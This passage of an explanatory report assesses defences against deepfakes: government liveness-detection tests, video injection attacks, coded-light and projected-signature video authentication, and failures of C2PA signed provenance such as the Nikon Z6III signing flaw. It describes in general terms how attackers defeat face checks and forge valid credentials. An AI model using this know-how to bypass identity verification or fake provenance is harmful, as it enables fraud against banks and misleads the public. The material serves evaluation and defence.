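The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then tested complete products at the Maryland Test Facility. Its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) covered identity documents, face matching and liveness, and kept the vendors anonymous. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the liveness part involved six active and 15 passive systems, about 660 people and more than 1,200 presentation attacks.

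Volunteers used the active systems in person, while testers ran the passive systems on images they had already collected. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, DHS wanted products to accept fewer than 3% of attacks and reject fewer than 3% of genuine people. It also wanted active checks to take under 30 seconds and satisfy more than 90% of users.

Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. One system accepted 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, the cheapest kind, although the median system accepted only 2%. Results worsened as the attacks became more elaborate. DHS counted each active system separately on iPhones and Android phones. Ten of these 12 combinations met its benchmark for Class A attacks, the simplest, but only six did for Classes B and C.

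Active checks were much harder on genuine users, rejecting between 3.5% and 58.6% of them depending on the product and phone, so none met the benchmark. The median active system accepted 85% of genuine users. Sessions took between 22 and almost 40 seconds. Active systems failed on 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 or over. The testers didn't find consistent gaps by gender, race or skin tone.

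Passive systems were easier to use. The worst accepted only 62% of genuine users, but the median system made no errors, and nine of the 15 met the 3% benchmark. RIVTD gives little support to the idea that a verifier must make people move to be safe, since equal numbers of active and passive systems stopped every attack.

If an attack works 1% of the time, all 300 attempts will fail in about one in 20 tests of this size, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A perfect score therefore rules out, with reasonable confidence, only success rates above roughly 1%. It rules out less if the testers kept reusing the same few masks, and it gives almost no evidence about masks they didn't own.

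### RIVR

DHS followed up in 2025 with the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which tested six active and 12 passive liveness systems. The liveness results were better than the rally's results on identity documents but far worse than its results on face matching, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

Eight of the 12 passive systems met the standard for accepting genuine users, but only one, from the American company Paravision, met the threshold for stopping attacks. It accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Only two others came close on attacks. Among the active systems, two met the threshold for attacks and one met the stricter goal by accepting none.

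Vendors could reveal which anonymous system was theirs, and those with good results did. The table shows the three strongest.

| Vendor | Group | Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds to analyse |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds for the session |
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% | Under 20 seconds for the session |

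Idemia's was the only active system in RIVR to meet every threshold. The limit for rejecting genuine users was 5%. The limit for attacks must have been looser than RIVTD's 3%, because Idemia passed with an APCER of 3.3%. With a looser limit, more products passing in RIVR would have been weak evidence of progress, and fewer systems stopped every attack than in RIVTD.

An "active" test also doesn't have to involve gestures. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the vendor's own press release, says that the active test covered the whole capture process with real users and that the company's product asks for no gestures. Its score is evidence for controlling how the app takes the picture, but not evidence that nodding and blinking work. The vendor reports a 3.4% rejection rate on Android phones, so the 6% comes from iPhones.

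Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* gives another reason to look beyond averages. Aware entered one active and one passive system. It says the active system blocked every Class A and B attack and the passive one blocked every Class C attack, the most expensive kind to mount. But the passive system missed the overall threshold, so it must have let through some of the cheaper attacks, which a fraudster with a limited budget would use.

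Before the government tests, buyers relied mostly on certificates from private laboratories such as iBeta. According to Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta*, iBeta passes a product only if it accepts no attacks, but often allows it to reject up to 15% of genuine users, and publishes only the pass. Paravision did well in RIVR, the government test, so it has an interest in promoting it. The company reports perfect scores for its own product at iBeta's Level 2, and Identy.io reports them for its product at Levels 1 and 2. Neither product was perfect in RIVR, so certified products can still differ in ways that a bank would notice.

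### A million checks

Suppose a bank runs a million identity checks, and 1,000 of them are presentation attacks. A check with an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER of 0.5%, close to Paravision's figures, stops 983 attackers and lets in 17. It also rejects 4,995 of the 999,000 genuine customers, so attackers make up about one in six of the people it rejects.

| | APCER 1.7%, BPCER 0.5% | APCER 0%, BPCER 6% |
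|---|---|---|
| Attackers accepted | 17 | 0 |
| Genuine customers rejected | 4,995 | 59,940 |
| Attackers as a share of all rejections | 16% | 1.6% |

The second column uses Identy.io's rate of zero successful attacks and its iPhone rejection rate. The stricter product stops the last 17 attackers but adds 54,945 needless rejections, more than 3,000 for each attacker. If a needless rejection costs the bank $10 of staff time, the stricter product pays for itself only when a successful attack costs more than about $32,000. It would pay for itself on a payment as large as the one Arup's employee authorised, but probably not on a new account with a low spending limit.

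A bank normally lets a rejected customer try again, and it can't tell which of the rejected people are attackers. If each attempt had an independent 1.7% chance of succeeding, three tries would give an attacker a 5% chance, and about 50 of the 1,000 would get in. Retries help genuine customers less than they would if attempts were independent, because the old phone or dim room that caused the first failure is still there for the second.

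All of this assumes that every attacker holds something up to the camera. If 300 of the 1,000 use injection and the product can't detect it, the bank lets in those 300 plus about 12 of the others. The published APCER is still 1.7%, but 31% of the attackers get in.

### Why the scores leave out injection

RIVTD and the first RIVR reported how often products accepted presentation attacks, but their liveness results include no rate for injection. The published liveness measures therefore don't support the vendor Incode's description of RIVR as having tested resistance to injection. This gap matters because presentation attacks are mostly manual, whereas someone who can push false data into a system once can repeat it at volume, as experts from the European Association for Biometrics explain in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

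In 2022, independent researchers published LiveBugger, a test framework, and used it to show that the face-verification services cloud companies sell to other businesses were vulnerable to deepfakes. Most of the services had no defence aimed at deepfakes. Some that did caught high-quality fakes but missed low-quality ones, which suggests that they had learned to detect particular flaws. Apps built on these services inherited the weakness, and the vendors confirmed the findings.

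Four years later, in the age-check study described earlier, pointing a phone at a screen got past five providers, and the study's two software methods did better. Companies had deployed these checks under new laws, so the result is closer to ordinary practice than RIVR's, which came from companies that applied to enter.

In the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up Digital Identity Verification Helps Stop Fraud Before It Starts*, a witness whose team tracks fraud told the US Congress that criminals beat liveness checks at digital banks and tax preparers. They combine stolen identities with deepfake video, using "nothing more exotic than face swapping software available to anyone". The statement includes no success rate, so it shows that the attack works on some live services but not how often.

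Figures on the growth of injection come mostly from companies that sell protection against it. iProov (2026), a British liveness vendor, reports that injection attacks on iPhones and iPads rose 740% in 2025. The starting number may have been very small, and the figure counts only the attacks that iProov detected. A market report by Biometric Update and the consultancy Goode Intelligence, written for people choosing products, forecasts more than four billion injection attacks by 2028. That forecast counts automated attempts, so it is weak evidence of how many will succeed.

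### Testing for injection

A product can examine the incoming pictures for signs that they are fake, or it can block the routes by which false data enter, such as virtual cameras, phone emulators, and tampering with the connection between an app and its server. Examining the pictures is a passive check of the file, so all the limits in the previous section apply. Blocking the routes is ordinary computer security, and its difficulty doesn't depend on how realistic the fake is.

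Germany's federal cybersecurity agency was already studying injection attacks with the European Association for Biometrics in 2021. In November 2024, the European standards body CEN published *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099), the first formal specification for testing defences against them. The current version from the Swedish standards institute SIS, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), sets out the kinds of injection attack, the defences, and how a laboratory should plan a test, including checks that the product still accepts genuine users.

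Laboratories don't test presentation attacks under the specification, because an older international standard covers them, so a buyer needs both results. The specification also excludes the evaluation of cryptographic hardware such as secure elements, which are chips that protect secret keys. A product that relies on the phone's hardware to authenticate the camera therefore needs a further assessment of that hardware. The experts from the European Association for Biometrics think signed assurance from a camera's built-in software is technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon.

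Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that members of the International Organization for Standardization voted to develop an international version, ISO/IEC 25456, starting from the European text. Specialists in biometrics and information security are writing it together. The draft is likely to grade attacks by difficulty, so a certificate would show how hard an attack the product withstood. That would be an improvement on a simple pass, provided buyers ask for the grade.

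The European standard ETSI EN 119 461 already requires such testing for remote identity checks. Its American counterpart, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues), added requirements for detecting injection in its 2025 revision, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against the guidelines, has since turned the new rules into criteria that assessors can check. According to the reading of iProov (2025), which sells products to meet the rules, services at the middle of NIST's three assurance levels must detect presentation attacks and analyse media for signs of AI generation when no staff member attends the check.

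FaceTec, another liveness vendor, commented on the second draft, which required systems to accept fewer than 15% of attempted impersonations. The measure counts only attacks that also pass the face match. At that limit, up to 149 of the 1,000 attackers in the example could still get in. FaceTec also complained that the draft didn't require vendors to follow the international standard for testing presentation attacks.

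NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* combines liveness checks with other safeguards. It requires providers to monitor whether their fraud checks still work, and recommends periodic independent tests that include simulated attacks. It also recommends checking whether a phone number has recently moved to a new device, and offering a trained human referee to people who fail an unattended check. The referee matters for the older users whom RIVTD's active systems rejected so often, although a referee on a video call faces the same real-time swaps as anyone else.

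DHS has begun to close the gap in its own tests. Kimery's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (2026) reported on 21 September that the department was extending the rally to both kinds of fake. Two weeks later, Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (2026) covered the benchmarks for the second round. The results will be most useful to a bank if DHS sends some of the deepfakes directly into the video feed, bypassing the camera. A deepfake shown to the camera on a tablet is a screen attack, and the median product in RIVTD already stopped 98% of attacks with screens and printouts.

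## Can coded light mark a scene so that later fakes show?

A live check works only if the verifier is on the call. A speech is harder to protect, because strangers film it on their own phones and the people who later judge the clips weren't there. The organisers can't make every phone sign its files, but they control the lights, so they can use a lamp to add a secret signal to every recording made in the room.

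In 2003, before deepfakes, *Improvements to time bracketed authentication* proposed lamps whose brightness followed the speaker's voice or a live radio signal. Anyone who changed the soundtrack would also have to redraw the shifting highlights and shadows. *Noise-Coded Illumination For Forensic And Photometric Video Analysis* (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the voice with a secret code that looks like noise.

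### A lamp with a secret flicker

A computer generates a long string of random-looking numbers, the code, and a controller makes the lamp very slightly brighter or dimmer to match. For one pixel in a still scene, the camera records:

y(t) = (l + c(t)) × r + n(t)

Here y(t) is the pixel's value in frame t, l is the lamp's normal power, c(t) is the code and n(t) is noise. The number r is the share of the lamp's light that reaches the camera from that point in the scene. It is large for a white shirt facing the lamp and close to zero for anything in the lamp's shadow.

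Someone who knows the code can recover r by multiplying each frame's value by the code, adding up the results, and dividing by the sum of the squared code values. The steady light and the noise mostly cancel because they are unrelated to the code. Suppose the lamp's power is 100, the code raises or lowers it by 2, and r is 0.5 for a point on the wall. The last row of the table is for an object that a forger pasted in from other footage.

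| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +2 | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wall | 52 | 49 | 50 | 52 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| Pasted object | 50 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 49 | 51 | 51 |

For the wall, the products add up to 14 and the squared code values to 32, so the estimate is 14/32, or about 0.44, close to the true 0.5. For the pasted object, the estimate is −0.06, close to zero. Repeating this calculation for every pixel gives a dim picture of the scene lit only by that lamp, which Michael and colleagues call a code image.

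The code also shows when the camera was recording. If the analyst tests the wall against a different stretch of the code, say +2, +2, +2, −2, −2, +2, −2, −2, the estimate drops to 0.06. Software can therefore slide the whole code along the video to find the stretch that matches.

Real signals are much fainter than this, so most of the experiments used 450 frames, or 15 seconds at 30 frames a second, and averaged pixels in blocks of four. Averaging improves the signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of the number of values, here √1,800, or about 42. A flicker a tenth as strong as a pixel's noise is then about four times as strong as the noise that remains. To find the time, the software can average the entire frame, which reduces the noise far more, so it can often recover the timing in conditions that ruin the code image.

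### What an edit does to the code

In an untouched video, the matching position in the code advances by one frame for every frame of video, so a plot of code position against video frame is an unbroken diagonal line. A cut makes the line jump by the amount of time missing.

Michael and colleagues filmed an interview with three cameras, then spliced in replies from the sound check so that the guest seemed to support using fake video in political campaigns. The plot showed that the guest had given those answers before the interviewer asked the questions. In other tests they slowed one clip to 0.6 times its speed, sped up part of another, and hid cuts in two more with software that generates in-between frames. All four edits still showed after YouTube and Reddit compressed the videos. Edits like these need no AI, and in 2018 the Trump administration used a partly sped-up clip to justify suspending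 the journalist Jim Acosta's press credentials.

Objects inserted into a video show up in its code images. In a conference room, the researchers gave an LED lamp and a large monitor separate codes, built from different frequencies so that software could recover a code image for each. They then edited a stuffed animal onto the table in the video. It looked normal in the video but was dark in both code images and cast no shadow in either. The shadow of a real person's head, which a ceiling light had almost hidden in the video, was clear in the lamp's code image.

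A surface is suspicious if the coded lamp clearly lights it in the video but it is black in the code image. A dark patch alone isn't proof of tampering, since black cloth, shadowed corners and overexposed highlights also look dark there.

### Light levels, movement and compression

The researchers filmed nine real scenes, some with handheld phones. At one public event, an audience of more than 100 people didn't notice the coded light. The lamp cost under $50 and needed changes to its circuitry, while ordinary screens needed only software.

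But people are very sensitive to slow flicker. Kawachi, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras*, showed 15 people a light that alternated between two levels only 3% apart, and they noticed it 98.67% of the time. This doesn't conflict with the result from Michael and colleagues, who spread their code over frequencies from 2 to 9 Hz and make it weakest where the eye is most sensitive. But a host who strengthens the code to make it easier to recover will soon make it visible to the audience.

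Kawachi and colleagues avoid the problem by alternating between two mixtures of coloured LEDs that look like the same white to people but not to cameras. Viewers reported flicker 9.33% of the time, compared with 2.67% when the light was steady. Phones read a 128-bit message from a ten-second clip without errors, though only in still scenes. The message can hold a time and place, but it doesn't describe the scene, so it is less useful for finding an inserted object.

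Sunlight is a bigger obstacle. Random noise in the arriving light grows with the square root of its brightness, so four times as much uncoded light doubles the noise. At the same camera exposure, the analyst would need a clip four times as long to make up for it. In the outdoor test, the usual method couldn't determine the time from the clip. The researchers recovered it by giving more weight to shaded patches and surfaces facing away from the sun.

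Movement is also a problem, because few people keep still for 15 seconds. Michael and colleagues steady handheld footage before analysing it and filter out sudden changes in brightness, but constant motion that software can't track still causes difficulty. Heavy compression damages the code images before it damages the timing, so in a poor copy of a viral clip the method is better at detecting cuts than added objects.

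### What if the forger knows about the code?

Michael and colleagues give two reasons why knowing the method doesn't help a forger much. First, the flicker looks like extra noise to anyone without the code, and a generator couldn't learn this particular code from any amount of public training video. Second, a forger who gets the code still has to make the video agree with the picture lit by each coded lamp, with the right shadows in both. When they tested several attacks by forgers who knew the method, the fakes tended to have visible errors. The flicker carries a picture of the original scene, so a small mistake in estimating the code can leave traces of that scene in the fake.

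If the code leaks, the protection is much weaker. It then depends on how hard it is to work out what one lamp contributes to the light in a room, and AI is getting better at that. Küchler and colleagues tested image editors on switching a visible lamp on or off in real photographs, and the best ones already did it well.

The researchers also acknowledge that edits are especially hard to detect when they change how much light a surface reflects but not its shape. The wording on a placard is a pattern of light and dark on a flat surface, so a careful forger might be able to alter it undetected. The paper's examples of disinformation include a 2020 campaign video in which someone doctored a sign to make Joe Biden seem to address the wrong crowd.

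### Who holds the code?

Anyone checking a recording needs the code, but publishing it would give it to forgers too. A newspaper therefore has to ask whoever holds the code, and Michael and colleagues leave open how to manage that access.

The host of an event is the obvious party to hold the code, but may have an interest in whether a clip passes the check. Suppose a minister says something embarrassing under the ministry's own coded lamps. The ministry could refuse to release the code, or release a false one so that the genuine clip fails. A false code would also fail on every other recording of the speech, which would expose the trick if several people had filmed it, but this safeguard is missing when there is only one clip.

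A dishonest host could also stage an event with actors, and the video would produce perfect code images because the lamp marks whatever it shines on. The lamps protect only the rooms they light. If a fake shows the minister talking in a hotel corridor, the missing code doesn't reveal the forgery, because a real video shot there would have no code either.

### Projecting a description of the speaker

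*Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures (Extended Version)* (Schwartz, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriLight, a system from Columbia University and MIT that puts a description of the speech itself into the light. A camera near the stage watches the speaker, and software measures the face and its movements in 4.5-second windows. The software reduces the identity of the face to 150 bits and the movements of the face and lips to another 150.

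Unlike SHA-256, these hashes give similar outputs for similar inputs. They have to, because a phone filming from the side never measures quite the same movements. The share of bits that differ gives an estimate of the angle between two sets of measurements. Sets 18 degrees apart would differ in about 15 of the 150 bits, and unrelated sets in about 75.

The system adds a window number, a date and a short authentication code computed with a secret key. During the next window, a small projector casts the hashes and this added data onto a nearby wall or podium as a faint, changing grid. To check a clip, software reads the grid, tests the authentication code, and compares the hashes with the face in the video.

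Schwartz and colleagues recorded 20 people reading aloud and made more than 2,300 deepfakes from the footage. The hashes separated real from fake with an AUC of at least 0.99, and the system caught every fake it could analyse. It couldn't find the grid in 36 videos, all from one person's session. Most of its mistakes were genuine videos labelled fake.

Short edits are harder to catch. The AUC was 0.98 when a deepfake replaced a whole 4.5-second window, and at least 0.90 when 30% or more of the window was fake. Edits covering 10% to 20% of a window can be as short as 0.45 seconds, which is long enough to add the word "not", and for these the AUC fell to 0.72.

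The grid survived a 90% cut in the video's data rate, but the camera has to stay still and keep the whole grid in view. Without zoom, it must also be within about three metres, which rules out most of a large audience. The projector is too dim to work in ambient light above about 4,000 lux, and direct sun can reach 100,000. The system doesn't check clothing or the background.

Schwartz and colleagues also tested their system against attacks designed with full knowledge of how it works. They retrained two deepfake models to pass the check. The face-swap model never succeeded, and the other passed only by reproducing the speaker's original expressions. Adding faint distortions to the frames worked 4.5% of the time at the strongest setting, but the result visibly flickered. Columbia Technology Ventures' *Light-based signature platform for deepfake prevention* calls the signatures tamper-resistant,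 but Schwartz and colleagues write that successful attacks aren't fundamentally impossible. For example, someone could point the unit at a screen playing a fake speech. They propose a depth sensor to counter this, but the prototype doesn't have one yet.

VeriLight doesn't solve the problem of who holds the secret key either. Its light channel is too slow to carry a signature that anyone could check, so clips have to go to a cloud service that has the key.

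An earlier scheme by Shahid and Roy (2023) displayed changing QR codes beside a speaker to describe the sound of the speech. According to Schwartz and colleagues, the scheme's accuracy fell below 90% beyond two feet, and the codes were conspicuous.

### Can a forger copy the light from a real video?

Schwartz and colleagues object that noise-coded illumination needs a trained analyst, which Michael and colleagues accept, and that a forger could copy the signal from a real video onto a fake, because the code does not depend on what happens in the room. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) describes the same weakness in digital watermarks, where a forger can move a valid signature onto footage the signer never saw.

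The criticism is only partly fair. The code doesn't depend on the scene, but the flicker that reaches the camera does, because it also carries r for every pixel. Flicker copied from a real video should therefore contain the original room's code image, which won't match the fake. It's unclear how reliably an analyst would spot the mismatch in a compressed clip, since neither team has tested the other's system.

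### A badge that holds no secret

*Moiré Video Authentication* (Qing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a badge worn by the speaker instead of a lamp. The badge is made of ribbed plastic over finely printed lines, and the two layers produce broad bands that slide as the badge or the camera moves. Optics links the movement of the bands to the movement of the badge in the picture, so software measures the correlation between them, which should be close to 1 in a real video.

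The average correlation was 0.87 in 87 real videos. The researchers also gave three video generators real opening frames and kept the 92 most convincing of the 321 results, which had an average correlation of 0.57. Correlations varied enough that the two groups overlapped. If both sets of correlations followed bell curves, the AUC would be about 0.88.

In a test of the theory, badges that the researchers rendered in Blender, a free 3D graphics program, averaged 0.99, higher than the real ones. Qing and colleagues warn that future generators could pass by tracing light through the two layers, but conventional graphics software already does this. The badge relies on a public law of optics, so anyone who can calculate it can pass the test, whereas a coded lamp also depends on numbers that the forger doesn't have. The researchers acknowledge that a face swap also passes if it leaves the badge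 unchanged.

### Independent tests

Michael and colleagues posted their paper on 30 July 2025. By early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published an attack on noise-coded illumination or a replication of it. The lack of published attacks is weak evidence that the method is secure, because forgers have little reason to attack a research prototype. Outsiders can test VeriLight more easily, since Schwartz and colleagues have published their code and instructions for building the hardware.

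## What does signed provenance prove, and how has it failed?

Only someone who holds the secret can check coded lamps and projected signatures. Checking a digital signature requires no secret, so if a camera signed every picture as it took it, a newspaper or a court could check the file without help from the photographer or the event's host.

The main standard for signed provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Adobe, Microsoft and others set up in 2021. It released version 1.0 of its specification on 26 January 2022, according to *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024). C2PA (2025) defines provenance as "the facts about the history of a piece of digital content". A C2PA manifest is the signed record of those facts, and apps show it to users as Content Credentials. Leica launched the first camera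 with the feature in 2023, and some Sony, Canon, Nikon and Google devices now have it.

### Inside a manifest

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. The camera builds the manifest in five steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are short statements about the file, such as the camera model, the time, and the fact that a camera captured the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the file's bytes and stores it as another assertion, known as a hard binding. The hash has to leave out the part of the file that holds the manifest, because a file can't contain its own hash. The camera may leave out other parts too, and everything it leaves out is the exclusion range.
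3. It lists the assertions, each with its own hash, in a single record called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with its private key and attaches the certificate for that key.
5. If it has a connection, it can send the signature to a time-stamping authority, an independent service that adds the current time and signs the result.

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes the assertions as signals that help a person judge how far to trust the file. If someone changes an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in the claim, and changing the claim to match invalidates the signature.

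A validator is software that tests the signature, traces the certificate back to an authority on C2PA's trust list, and recomputes the file's hash. The trust list matters because anyone can make their own certificate and use it to produce a mathematically valid signature. The software engineer Sean Goedecke counted only 26 certificates on the official list.

If a picture editor crops the flood photograph, the camera's hash no longer matches the file, so the editing software writes a second manifest with a new hash, a list of the edits and its own signature. The camera's manifest stays in the file, and the new one points back to it. A reader can then see that a camera took the picture and that a named program cropped it.

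Cropping the picture weakens the camera's link in this chain. A reader who has only the cropped file can check the camera's signature but can't recompute the hash of the original, so they have to rely on the editing software having checked the original when the editor opened it. If the picture matters enough, the newspaper can produce the original file so that its hash can be checked directly.

### What a valid result leaves open

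| Question | What a valid manifest tells the verifier |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the file since signing? | No, apart from bytes in the exclusion range |
| Who signed it? | Someone using a key that an authority on the trust list certified |
| When? | Only as much as the timestamp is worth |
| Did a lens capture this scene? | Only if the signing device refuses to sign anything else |
| Is the caption true? | Nothing |

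These answers assume that nobody has stolen the key and that the signature algorithm is sound. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) add that how much to trust the content depends on how much the reader trusts the signer. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so this caveat doesn't come from an opponent.

### The Nikon Z6III

The item in the fourth row of the table failed first. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware 2.00 for the Z6III, a camera that cost about $2,500 at launch. Nikon said the Z6III was its first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service, which adds C2PA signatures and is mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. The feature was officially still in beta, but any owner could register.

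About a week later the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign a picture it hadn't taken. He owned two Z6IIIs and had enabled signing on only one. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode led that camera to sign an image whose entire visible content came from the other. A public verification website accepted the result. Horshack hadn't tampered with the cryptography. The camera's software evidently treated any picture it assembled as one it had captured.

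Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported the same day. Within weeks Horshack also obtained a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the generator's output, so it had none of the screen patterns that a re-recorded picture can show.

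Nikon then emailed its users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, and that pictures signed with them "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Early adopters lost the credentials on their genuine photographs as well as on the forgeries.

Neither measure fully solved the problem. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explained that a camera that already had a certificate could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud. Revoking the certificates had little effect on the public validators, which didn't check for revocation by default. When Horshack turned the check on, the forgeries failed validation, and Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic. heise's *Photo news* compared the problem with web browsers, which also depend on certificates that may need revoking.

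Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026). More than six months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on the AI image as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither told the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

Nikon still hasn't publicly repaired its signing feature, more than a year after one owner with two ordinary cameras defeated it in about a week. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the service was still off. The next firmware came out on 14 October, and Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists fixes for exposure and autofocus but nothing about signing.

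### A formal analysis of the standard

The Nikon flaw was one company's mistake, but the slow response to it resulted from the C2PA standard. In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and the forensics company Hacker Factor published the first independent security analysis of C2PA, which they revised in June.

Part of their work was a formal analysis, in which researchers write a protocol down as exact rules, assume an attacker who can read, block and replace messages, and use software to search for every way the exchange could end. They also assume that the attacker can't break the signatures themselves, so any fault they find is in how the protocol combines its parts.

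C2PA claims that validators can detect tampering with the manifest and changes to the file outside the exclusion range. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a trustworthy system also needs the signer and validator to agree on the time of signing, different validators to reach the same verdict on the same file, and validators to detect a change anywhere in the file. They found that C2PA met none of these goals, including the two it claims.

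The most serious fault, and the one behind the pug example, is that the specification makes revocation checks optional, so a forger with a stolen key may keep signing after the theft is known. C2PA made the checks optional to protect privacy, because the only check it allows is a query to the certificate authority about one certificate, which reveals which certificates people are looking up. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that validators could instead download the whole list of revoked certificates and search it privately, but the specification forbids this.

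Timestamps have a different weakness. The timestamp covers the signature, but the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so someone can replace it without causing validation to fail. The displayed date therefore shows when somebody stamped the signature, which may not be when the camera made it. This is a problem in the stolen key case discussed at the start, which depends on whether a signature dates from March or July.

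The exclusion range also exists for a good reason, since a photographer may want to remove a picture's location before publishing it. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put its GPS data in that range. The researchers changed the location in one of its photographs, and a validator on C2PA's list of conforming products displayed the false place without a warning. C2PA never promised to protect those bytes, so the edit violates a goal set by its critics rather than one of its own. But a viewer who sees a location beside a valid credential can't tell that the signature doesn't cover it.

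A file from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. Golaszewski and colleagues blame such failures partly on expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. C2PA's conformance programme, which certifies products, relies largely on companies' own reports and does not examine the source code or test the product.

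Krawetz, the second author, has criticised C2PA for years, and readers may want to allow for that. But other people can check the main examples by running the same files through the same validators.

Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA version 2.3, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro included some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Revocation checks were still optional. Young and colleagues describe an improvement in version 2.3 that lets certificates record how secure the signing device was. A validator could then treat a signature from a protected server differently from one made on a hobbyist's laptop, although C2PA hadn't yet decided how to show the difference to the public.

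### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

Many AI companies also put a hidden watermark in their output. Software can drop a manifest without changing the picture, but a watermark is part of the picture and survives ordinary processing. Companies present the two as complementary, but checking one doesn't involve checking the other.

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images, added a watermark that identified them as AI-made, and signed them with manifests that mentioned only ordinary editing. All 500 images had a cryptographically valid manifest and a watermark that was still readable, a contradiction the researchers call an integrity clash.

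The specification allows this kind of misleading manifest because signers don't have to disclose that a picture came from AI. When the researchers uploaded an image with an honest manifest to the public Content Credentials website, the site labeled it as AI-generated. When they uploaded the same image with the misleading manifest, the site labeled it as edited by a person. The site's only warning was that the researchers' homemade certificate wasn't on the trust list.

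Checking both signals together solves the problem when both are present. The watermark holds 256 bits, and the check counts it as present if at least 75% of them, or 192, are correct. An unmarked image matches about 128 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 8, so its odds of reaching 192 are less than one in 100 trillion if the bits are independent. Marked images still matched at least 90% of the bits after compression, cropping and a simulated screenshot. The joint check classified all 3,500 test images correctly.

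That perfect score comes from a laboratory test in which the same people added and read the watermarks. A forger who removes the watermark first leaves only the misleading manifest, with no watermark to compare it against. Nemecek and colleagues say this is arguably worse than a manifest and watermark that contradict each other. Removal is realistic, since the winning entry in a 2024 competition they cite stripped a variety of image watermarks with little visible damage. The comparison is also impossible for images from models that never add a watermark.

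### Which combinations deserve confidence?

Young and colleagues examined the same signals from the defender's side. They considered media that an AI service creates and signs on its own secure servers, with a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. The fingerprint is a similarity hash, like those in VeriLight, but stored in the company's database. They listed 60 combinations of results that a verifier might see after various attacks and errors. Only 20 justify high confidence, and these fall into two situations.

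| What the verifier finds | Does the file match the signed hash? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A valid manifest in the file | Yes | High |
| No manifest, but a watermark that leads to a stored one | Yes | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest | No | Low, because someone has altered the file |
| Only a matching fingerprint | Not needed for a match | Lowest, useful to investigators |
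| None of these | No signed hash to compare | None |

The second row shows why it helps to link a watermark to a manifest. If an app removes the manifest, the verifier can use the watermark to fetch the original record from the company's store. But the hash still has to match. If the app also compressed the picture, as messaging apps usually do, the result drops to the third row, even though the picture may look exactly the same. Watermark lookup therefore helps only with files that have lost their manifest but are otherwise unchanged, a smaller group than the phrase "recoverable provenance" suggests.

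Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results, and that companies reserve the rest for forensic investigators. This seems sensible for labels on social media posts, but a news desk with a compressed clip of an explosion would probably prefer a low-confidence result to none.

They conclude that high confidence isn't feasible when an ordinary offline device, such as a camera, adds the provenance, because the owner can tamper with the device. They think the remedy is a secure chip that protects the signing process inside the camera.

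### Making a real photograph look fake

Forgers can also manipulate the signals to make authentic media seem synthetic or vice versa, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack.

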